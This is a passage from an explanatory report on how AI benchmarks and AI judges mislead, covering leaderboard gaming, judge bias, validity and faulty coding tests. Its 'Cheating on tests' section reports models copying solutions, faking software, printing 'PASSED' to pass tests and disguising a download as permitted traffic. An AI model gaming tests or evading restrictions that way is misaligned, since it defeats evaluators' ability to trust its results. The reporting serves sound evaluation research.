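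LMArena replied that it had published its policy on testing unreleased models in 2024, and that its leaderboard showed only the scores of released versions. This answers part of the criticism, because the 15 points gained by luck disappear if the final score comes from new votes after release. But a company with ten attempts still has an advantage over a company with one, because it can pick the version that Arena's voters like best, whether for its accuracy or its flattery.

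Access to data was also unequal. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of Arena's data, while a group of leading academic and non-profit labs received less than 1%. This was partly because of private testing. The site also showed some models to voters more often than others and quietly retired some models, which then stopped collecting data.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes an experiment to see whether this data gives companies an advantage. The experiment trained models on the same amount of material but varied the proportion that came from Arena. A moderate amount of Arena data raised scores on ArenaHard, a separate test in the style of Arena, by 112% in relative terms, but did little for other tasks. The effect on a model's position in the live ranking may be smaller. Learning from real users' questions is a legitimate way to improve a chatbot, but the small effect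 on other tasks suggests that a company can climb the ranking without making its model much better at anything else.

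## Using AI judges in place of human annotators

A GDPval comparison takes an expert more than an hour on average, which is too slow for a developer who wants to test every new version of a chatbot. Many developers therefore use an AI judge, a language model that grades or compares responses in place of a person.

The developer writes a prompt containing the user's question, one or more responses to judge, and the criteria, sometimes with a reference answer or a rubric. The developer also specifies the verdict's format so that a program can read it. For comparisons, developers commonly tell the model to be impartial, explain its choice briefly, and then give the letter of the better response.

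*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which helped establish the use of AI judges, discusses the trade-offs between having a judge compare two responses and having it score one. For comparisons, the number of possible pairs of models grows quickly, from 45 for ten models to 1,225 for fifty. Scoring needs only one judgement per response, but it can miss small differences, and the scores may shift when the developer changes the judge. A finer scale may not help to detect those differences, as *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites a benchmark on which GPT-4's ten-point scores distinguished only three levels of quality.

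AI judges are cheap and fast. *JudgeLM* (2023) paid about $4,000 for 100,000 GPT-4 judgements, or 4 cents each. Jha ran 5,000 judgements on a single workstation in between 49 and 122 minutes, depending on the model. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), developers now use AI judgements to compare models, supply rewards in training and filter AI-written training data.

### Order and output format

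An AI judge's verdict can depend on details unrelated to quality, such as the order of the responses. Jha had three open models compare pairs of responses from MultiPref, then swapped the order and asked again. The swap changed which response the model preferred in 45% of comparisons for one model and 24% for each of the other two. A judge that chose at random would change its preference about half the time, and one that always chose the first response would change it every time.

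The output format mattered even more. When Jha changed only whether a judge gave its answer as structured data or as a bare digit, the judge repeated its verdict on 47% of 500 items. The change switched 146 verdicts from the first response to the second and 3 the other way.

Developers can account for order by running every comparison both ways and recording a tie if the verdicts conflict. This doubles the number of judgements and provides no useful preference for pairs where the verdicts conflict. Format has no similar remedy, because finding out which format gives better verdicts requires comparing both with human labels.

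### What an agreement figure leaves out

Developers usually validate a judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators more than 80% of the time, about as often as the evaluators agreed with each other. The rate of agreement between people is essential for interpreting the judge's score, because 80% is poor if people agree with each other 95% of the time but very good if they agree only 70% of the time.

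Patwardhan and colleagues report that an automated GDPval grader based on GPT-5 agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. With the same correction for chance as before, agreement is about 0.31 for the grader and 0.42 between experts.

Even equal agreement would not make the grader and the experts interchangeable, because the direction of mistakes matters as well as their number. Suppose a model should win 50 of 100 comparisons. A person who gets 20 wrong, ten in each direction, still gives it 50 wins. A judge that gets only 15 wrong, 13 of them in the model's favour, gives it 61, which is a much less accurate score despite the fewer mistakes.

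The GDPval grader may have this kind of fault. It agreed less with experts on the work of capable OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues point to earlier evidence that models often favour their own responses. Such a bias would distort comparisons between OpenAI's models and other companies', which are one of the benchmark's main uses. Agreement was also highest for weak models, whose work is easy to tell from an expert's, so an average over old models may overstate how well the grader works on new ones.

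The 66% figure also leaves out 12 of the 220 public tasks, which the grader could not mark reliably. The grader had no internet access, could run only one programming language and struggled with sounds other than speech. OpenAI still recommends expert graders and does not consider the automated grader a full substitute for them.

A judge's measured agreement with humans also depends on which people supplied the labels. On items where a judge gave the same verdict in both orders, all three of Jha's judges agreed more often with crowdworkers than with experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. With all items included, the gaps shrink to between 2 and 4 points, and two of them could be due to chance. Jha suspects that the models learned crowdworkers' tastes from preference data, but could not check what data the developers had used. For a benchmark of medical advice, even a small bias toward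 crowdworkers' verdicts is a reason to validate the judge against pharmacists.

### Why nine judges can be worth two

Letting several AI judges vote is an obvious way to offset the quirks of any one judge. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), a study from Apple, tested this with nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three of the four tests used language puzzles, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and counted the majority answer among 100 people as correct. In the fourth, RewardBench, the judges chose the better of two responses, and the correct choice was already known.

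| Test | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Expected if errors were independent | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| Choosing an explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| Choosing a response (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The last column follows from how averages behave. If k judges make independent errors, each with variance v, the error of their average has variance v/k. If every pair of judges has errors with correlation φ, the variance is

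v × (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k,

because averaging cancels only the part of the errors that the judges do not share. A panel of n independent judges would have variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

On the first test the average correlation φ was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 independent ones. At this correlation, five judges would be equivalent to 1.95 and a hundred to only 2.52. The number can never exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6, however many judges are added.

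Unanimous verdicts were therefore much less reliable than they looked. On the first test, all nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, almost none would have been wrong. Choosing models from different companies helped little, since the most strongly correlated pair was Claude and Gemini. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

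Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentence pairs. Many of the pairs are ambiguous, and if nine models all choose the reading favoured by 40 of 100 people, all nine are marked wrong. But ambiguity can't explain all the shared errors, because the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and to about two on RewardBench. By a rougher estimate, ten people were equivalent to between four and six independent votes on the same puzzles.

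Kohli also tried Dawid-Skene and votes weighted by accuracy, which closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Balasubramanian and colleagues did better with a method that directly models the mistakes judges share, so more sophisticated aggregation may still be worth trying. A developer could also use the best single judge, but would need human labels to identify it.

### Close calls and contested responses

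Models also write alike, which may have the same cause. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models each write 50 metaphors about time. The metaphors formed two main clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

The same study tested how well models judge open-ended responses like these, where no single answer is right. For each of 50 prompts, 25 people rated each of 15 responses from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of ten pairs of responses. Jiang and colleagues measured how closely the average human ratings matched scores from four AI judges, six reward models and 56 ordinary language models. For the language models, the score was based on the probability the model assigned to the response. All three kinds of score matched human ratings less closely when the responses were similar in quality, and when people disagreed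 about them.

Some of this drop is inevitable, because when responses are about equally good, much of the difference between their average ratings is chance, which no judge can predict. A single person's ratings would probably also match the other 24 less well on these responses, and measuring this would show how much of the drop is due to the models.

The result still matters for training, because a judge that consistently favours one of two equally liked responses will train the chatbot to give that one. It also suggests that a judge validated on easy comparisons may do much worse at separating the best current models, whose responses are often close in quality.

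### Testing whether a judge can replace an annotator

A developer with both agreement figures still has to decide whether the judge is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test that needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out each annotator in turn and checks whether the judge matches the remaining people about as well as that annotator does, with some allowance for the judge's lower cost. The judge passes if it meets this standard for at least half the annotators.

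The test requires the same people to label every item, which is rare in crowdwork. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, remove this requirement:

1. Draw a random set of items, and three human labels for each.
2. Make a copy in which the judge's label replaces one of the three.
3. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for both versions.
4. Repeat this several hundred times. The judge passes if disagreement, which is 1 minus alpha, rises by less than 10% in at least 95% of the repeats.

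If the people have an alpha of 0.60, for instance, their disagreement is 0.40, so the mixed group's alpha has to stay above 0.56.

Omar and colleagues tried 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 when each used its best prompt. About 100 items were often enough for the test. One dataset also had known answers, so the test itself could be checked. On that dataset, the test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

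The result depended heavily on the task. Every judge passed the test on CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on four other datasets, including ones on persuasion and hate speech. Some failures were more serious than others. On expert ratings of photo captions, the best judge lowered alpha only from 0.87 to 0.85, but it failed because the experts agreed so closely that the test allowed almost no loss. On the Loneliness dataset, the best judge lowered alpha from 0.90 to 0.61.

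Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha among the human annotators is at least 0.2. Below 0.1, annotators agree so little that a judge answering at random can pass. Even when agreement is high, a judge that shares the annotators' mistakes will pass easily.

Passing the test also supports replacing only one annotator in a group of three, and many developers want to replace more. If a team replaces all three with the same model, it has only one opinion left. Kohli's results suggest that using three different models instead would add less than one independent vote.

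### Correcting a judge's score with human labels

A biased judge can still help to estimate how good a chatbot is, provided people label a sample of the responses. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the sample to estimate the judge's sensitivity, the share of correct responses it accepts, and its specificity, the share of incorrect responses it rejects. Then

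true accuracy = (judge's score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge marks 66% of 10,000 replies about medicines as correct. Pharmacists label a sample of 100 correct and 100 incorrect replies, and the judge accepts 90 of the correct ones and rejects 70 of the incorrect ones. The corrected accuracy is

(0.66 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.60 = 60%.

The judge overstates this chatbot's accuracy by 6 points. It would understate the accuracy of a chatbot that is truly 90% accurate, which would score 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84%. A real improvement of 30 points would therefore look like one of 18.

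By Lee and colleagues' formula, the corrected figure has a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 69%. If the developer ignored the judge and had pharmacists label 200 randomly chosen replies, the interval would be about 53% to 67%. With this judge and this many labels, the correction removes the bias but is no better than using the pharmacists alone. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction does better, which requires a more accurate judge.

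Prediction-powered inference uses the judge more efficiently. It starts from the human score on a random sample and adjusts it for luck in the draw:

estimate = human score on the sample + λ × (judge's score on the other replies − judge's score on the sample).

If the sample happens to contain unusually good replies, the judge will probably score it higher than the rest, and the formula lowers the estimate. The developer chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, and setting λ to zero ignores the judge. With many unlabelled replies, the share of human labels saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. In the medicine example the correlation is about 0.62, so the judge saves about 38% of the labels or, with all 200 labels, narrows the interval to about 55–65%.

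Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, combined AI judgments with human labels to estimate how much better one machine translation system was than another. The 95% intervals from one AI judge alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The combined intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human labels alone.

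Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, no such correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, the savings were even smaller. The limit applies to anyone testing the best available model, since no better model exists to judge it.

Reusing one sample of human labels for several chatbots is also risky. Suppose a second chatbot is right only 50% of the time, but its mistakes are more convincing, so the judge rejects only half of its wrong replies. Its raw score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70%. Correcting this with the first chatbot's error rates gives 0.40 / 0.60 = 67%, so the second chatbot appears 7 points better than the first when it is 10 points worse.

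Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal when comparing two models on exam questions. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for one model's answers and 1.38 for the other's; a sum of 1 means the verdicts are no better than chance. Developers should therefore label a separate sample for each model, at least until they have shown that the judge's error rates are stable. Most evaluations, however, treat the judge's output as the truth or apply rough fixes, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026).

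### Sending hard items to people

These corrections fix the average but not the individual verdicts, so the developer still doesn't know which replies are dangerous. Another approach is to keep the judge's verdict where it seems reliable and send the other items to people.

In Kohli's first test, the nine judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items, and their majority was right on only 63% of those. If people settled all 681 correctly, the overall error rate would fall from 28% to 2.9%, leaving only the 29 items on which the judges were unanimous but wrong. But people would have to read about two-thirds of the items, and they would never see those 29. They should therefore also check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts, as with expert adjudication of human labels.

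*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) combines this idea with statistical correction. The method chooses which models to run on each item, taking their costs into account, and requests human labels most often where the models leave the most uncertainty. It then weights the results to account for the uneven selection, as in active learning.

### Tasks that still need people

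The case for AI judges is strongest for simple, well-defined labels that people agree on, such as those in the restaurant reviews, and much weaker for open-ended professional work. *EuroExec* (2026) concludes that human evaluation is the best way to assess answers to executive decision tasks, although it tested only one AI judge. Its human evaluation could also be hard to repeat when new models come out, because the same experts may not be available.

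Some tasks need human annotators even when those annotators agree closely. The Loneliness dataset is the clearest example, since its annotators gave very consistent labels that no AI judge could reproduce. Specialist questions, such as those about drug interactions, need experts because an AI judge may make the same mistakes as a layperson.

When people disagree about values, an AI judge can pass a replacement test and still misrepresent many of them. Omar and colleagues simulated annotators from a larger and a smaller group with different views, and a judge that followed the larger group usually passed. They suggest running the test separately for each group, which requires at least three people from every group to label each item.

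## Why a benchmark score can fail to measure what people need

A benchmark can have correct gold labels and a reliable judge and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose a developer uses a multiple-choice pharmacy exam to test how safely a chatbot advises patients. A chatbot that scores 95% knows a lot of pharmacology, but safe advice also depends on asking patients what else they take, which the exam doesn't test. Construct validity is the degree to which scores support claims about the quality the developer wants to measure (here, safe advice).

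Psychologists developed the idea for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, list several parts of it. For the pharmacy exam, they raise these questions:

| Part | Question about the exam |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Does it look like a reasonable test of safe advice? |
| Content validity | Does it cover everything important, including when to send someone to hospital? |
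| Ecological validity | Do its questions resemble the messages that patients write? |
| Predictive validity | Do chatbots with higher scores later give patients better advice? |
| Convergent validity | Do its scores agree with other tests of safe advice? |
| Discriminant validity | Do its scores differ from those on tests of unrelated skills? |
| Criterion validity | Do its scores match an accepted standard, such as pharmacists' reviews of real conversations? |

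The exam has reasonable face validity, but its ecological validity is poor because each question states every relevant fact and lists the possible answers. Predictive validity matters most to patients, but checking it is expensive because it requires studying what happens when people use the chatbot.

### How benchmark papers handle validity

Bean, Kearns and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini reduced those to 522. Then 29 experts chose 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models, and answered 21 questions about each.

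| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Chose at least some items at random | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Took items only from data that was easy to get | 12.3% |

Nearly half of the definitions covered contested ideas, such as "harmlessness", and only about 41% of the papers had a widely accepted definition. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Using easily available data can also make a score misleading. For example, a mathematics exam that bans calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how a model handles larger numbers.

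The lack of statistics is the easiest weakness to fix. On a 200-question benchmark, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so a two-point lead over another model is weak evidence that the model is better.

These percentages are approximate, because the experts' answers are themselves annotations. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, agreement averaged only 0.52 on a kappa-type measure. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

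It makes eight recommendations:

1. Define the quality, and measure any component skills separately.
2. Keep other skills out of the score, for instance by not failing a right answer over its format.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task.
4. Explain the limitations of any reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, by checking for it and keeping some items private.
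6. Report uncertainty and compare models statistically.
7. Study the mistakes that models make.
8. Explain why the benchmark measures what it is supposed to.

The reviewers applied their advice to GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems. They consider it a generally valid test of the ability to solve such problems, but weaker evidence of "logical reasoning". Models also did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, probably because of contamination.

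Kearns, one of the reviewers, has tried to measure validity with a statistical model. Psychologists often explain many test scores by a few underlying abilities, but with language models the main "ability" this method finds tends to be the model's size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) instead treats size as a cause of ability, and ability as a cause of scores, with some measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard, this approach predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than an earlier method based on scaling laws. It shows which benchmarks' scores rise and fall together, but without data on real use it can't show that any of the benchmarks measure what people need.

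### Flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, shows how hard valid testing is, even when a program does the marking. Each task comes from an issue, such as a bug report, that developers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the issue and the old code, and writes a change, called a patch. Hidden tests then check that the patch solves the problem and breaks nothing else. Developers usually wrote those tests to check one particular fix, so a different fix that works can fail them.

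In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove the faulty tasks. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), 93 paid developers took part. Companies then widely quoted the benchmark when they released new models.

By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were causing the slow progress. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

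That is about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. The true share could be higher, because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. A model that solved every other task and none of these 82 would score 83.6%, not far above the best score at the time.

The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a narrow test, which accepts only one way of writing a correct solution. One issue was a request for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a working patch with a different name for the function would fail.

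Another 18.8% had wide tests, which check for things the task did not ask for. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the original developers fixed three issues at once. The task described only one of them, but the tests covered all three. Models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests because they had not fixed the other two.

OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One required a new setting called `edit_only`, which was not in the task description. The model's written reasoning included the detail that this setting was added to the software around version 4.1, which suggests that the model had been exposed to later documentation.

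To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task for up to 15 turns. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one issue and its fix from the task's ID alone. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a developer's comment word for word. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so another AI judge checked the strongest cases for leaks.

These examples show that models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) found many benchmark tasks open to contamination but fewer confirmed cases. It also questions an earlier study in which models were much better at locating the right file for SWE-bench Verified tasks than for others. OpenAI had selected the Verified tasks for their clear descriptions, so models could have done better on them without any memorisation.

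Tests can also be too easy to pass. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a project that wrote stronger tests and applied them to the top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. About 20% of the patches that had passed the original tests failed the stronger ones, and all 30 submissions changed rank.

### The replacement had similar problems

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks that typically need longer solutions. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter had picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while panels of five engineers judged 249 broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30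 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one case in which the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two.

The post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* had already warned about the benchmark in February, the day after OpenAI's recommendation. It reported an audit of 100 random tasks, which most often found that tests were too lenient. OpenAI's engineers reported this as the main fault in only 9.4% of the benchmark, but their search may have missed some cases because the filter relied partly on records of how models failed.

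*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, worked with Reflection AI to repair it. They fixed 391 tasks and dropped 89, which together made up 66% of the original tasks. But 223 of the fixes changed only the grading files, so the share of tasks with misleading instructions was lower than 66%.

When a fault in the instructions was confirmed, an engineer corrected the text. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or solution, then had to pass the hidden tests using only the new text. In one task, the tests required the name "Sample" for an application, but the instructions led models to write "Sample.app". No model had solved the task before the correction, and all five systems did afterwards. Dan and colleagues recommend using strong models to find such faults, because some appear only when a model writes a reasonable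 solution and the tests reject it.

On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, GPT-6 Astra 96.9% and Claude Haiku 5.5 87.2%. The benchmark is therefore still useful for comparing cheaper models, but of little use for ranking the best ones. The fixes were also public before developers trained these models, so some answers may still come from memory.

OpenAI has not named another replacement. It advises developers to examine SWE-Bench Pro results carefully and wants experienced programmers to write new tasks specifically for testing. New tasks will need checking too, since *TestJack* (2026) classified the instructions as incomplete for 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, another coding benchmark.

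### Cheating on tests

A model can also pass a task without working out the solution itself. While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, researchers found that one leading model had copied the original developers' solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. When they blocked GitHub, the model passed only 237 of those tasks.

Even with the internet blocked, some agents that could not download a piece of software built a fake version outside their patch, and the tests accepted it. Dan and colleagues also showed that an agent could get full marks without editing any of the project's code, by replacing the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED". They now move each patch to a clean copy of the project before testing it, which removes anything the agent changed elsewhere.

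On the final 642 tasks with open internet access, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 runs and downloaded the task's own project in 25. Gemini 3.8 Flash faked or altered software outside its patch in 3 tasks, and once disguised a download request as permitted traffic. These counts come from a single benchmark and include only the tricks that Dan and colleagues caught. With the safeguards in place, Gemini 3.8 Flash still solved 94.9% of the tasks, so a model that sometimes cheats may also be able to solve tasks without cheating.

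### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions written by nearly 1,000 experts. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how the organisers, led by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, chose the questions. Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes, and a question went forward only if leading models failed it. Experts with graduate degrees then reviewed it.

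Keeping only the questions that models fail favours questions with wrong gold labels, because a model that answers such a question correctly appears to fail. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong labels. If models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions and never match the wrong labels, 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones remain. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%.

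FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, found that published research contradicted the answers to 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It blamed the incentives used to collect the questions. Human reviewers were supposed to catch such mistakes, but they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of Humanity's Last Exam questions are wrong or misleading*. The figure in that headline applies only to the text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that Scale AI later ran its own check and put the error rate at 18%.

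FutureHouse released a smaller set of checked questions, and *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attempted to correct the whole exam. Experts, with help from AI models, confirmed 668 questions, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. The revised questions did not necessarily all have wrong answers, since some revisions may only clarify an assumption or correct notation.

Eight models scored an average of 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised version. On questions where the original problem or answer was wrong, the gain was 30 to 40 points. The models' earlier scores were therefore probably too low. But AI models helped to find and fix the errors, which may have biased some corrections towards answers that models tend to give.

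Developers can use models' answers to decide which questions to check first for errors. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked six models of increasing ability each question 20 times and flagged questions on which weaker models did suspiciously better than stronger ones. They flagged 48% to 58% of questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test, but 4% to 8% in MATH. A flag does not prove that a question has an error, and the share of GSM8K questions flagged ranged from 4% to 28% depending on which models they used.

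### When people have to use the answers

Even a test with a perfect answer key may not predict how well a model works when people use it. In the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, the chatbots did well alone but poorly when members of the public used them, and the transcripts show where things went wrong.

| Stage | Cases with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model receives the full scenario | 94.9% |
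| Model talks to a participant and suggests conditions | 66–73% |
| Participant gives a final answer | Less than 34.5% |

Part of the first drop came from missing information. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out something important. The second drop came after the model had made a useful suggestion. Models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, 34% of them correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, 38.7% of them correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking the correct suggestions.

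The study randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to use either a chatbot running one of three models or their usual sources. People in the control group, who used their usual sources, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who used a chatbot. Chatbot users did no better than the control group at choosing what to do, with options ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

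The researchers also tried to make the test more realistic by having an AI model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but how well they did on a given scenario had no relationship to how well real people did on it. The simulated patients also varied much less than people when choosing care. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, they were either right every time or wrong every time.

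The participants were acting out scenarios, and someone with real symptoms might try harder or panic. Another trial with people could show whether newer models do better with patients, which an exam score can't show.

### When maintainers have to accept the code

Software can also pass a test without being useful. Maintainers, who look after a software project, decide whether to merge a patch into its main code. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, tested whether they would accept AI-written patches. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, without being told who had written each patch.

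Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They approved 68%, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. A model with 34% approval would therefore score 50%.

After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automated tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some patches had poor style, but others broke other parts of the code or did not fix the original problem.

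The adjustment is uncertain because it is based on only 47 human patches. The 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error do not include this uncertainty. The models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, also had only one attempt, while human developers normally revise their work after comments. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. In an earlier, smaller study, METR (2025) found no patch that was ready to merge, but estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to fix each one.

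METR also asked maintainers about patches that had failed the tests. The maintainers found only one valid solution among 27 issues, which suggests that the tests unfairly reject fewer patches than OpenAI's audit indicated. But the sample is small, and OpenAI deliberately chose difficult tasks. Maintainers may also reject a working patch because they dislike how it is written.

### Jobs that benchmarks leave out

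Most work has no suitable benchmark. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 benchmarks with a US government list of 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks. An AI judge matched benchmark questions to these tasks, and Mercor counted a task as covered if it had at least five matches. Only 924 tasks, about 5%, met this standard.

Those tasks belong to 208 occupations. Coverage is best in computing and mathematics, where 29 of 36 occupations have at least one covered task, compared with 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. Benchmarks cover many of the tasks that lawyers do but hardly any that legal secretaries do. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

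Mercor sells the work of experts who write such tests, so it has a commercial interest in showing that more are needed. Its method also makes coverage look low, because it leaves out benchmarks that models have already mastered, requires most of the included benchmarks to be public and limits the number for each type of job. Mercor acknowledges that the results are provisional. But the method can also overstate coverage, because a single task is enough for an occupation to count as covered. For example, five questions about filling in a form could be enough to cover a pharmacist's job.

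### The case for imperfect benchmarks

Faults in a benchmark matter much less for detecting large improvements than for comparing close rivals. Suppose no model can solve 82 of the 500 tasks in SWE-benchVerified. If the overall score rises from 40% to 60%, the score on the other 418 tasks rises from 48% to 72%. The benchmark understates the improvement but still shows it. The faults become serious when models approach the maximum score, because a lead of a few points may come from memorised solutions or lucky guesses about a function's name.

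METR's results support a moderate version of this defence. Maintainers' approval of AI patches rose with successive models, as test scores did. It seemed to rise about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level and shrank when METR looked only at the best model of each period. METR says its results are not a reason to stop using benchmarks to compare models.

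Kearns also argues that many flawed benchmarks together can give a good estimate of an ability because their separate errors average out. This is a sensible reason not to rely on one score, but averaging can't remove an error that all the benchmarks share. If every medical test includes a complete description of the patient, adding more of them will not show how the model performs when a patient forgets to mention their anticoagulant.
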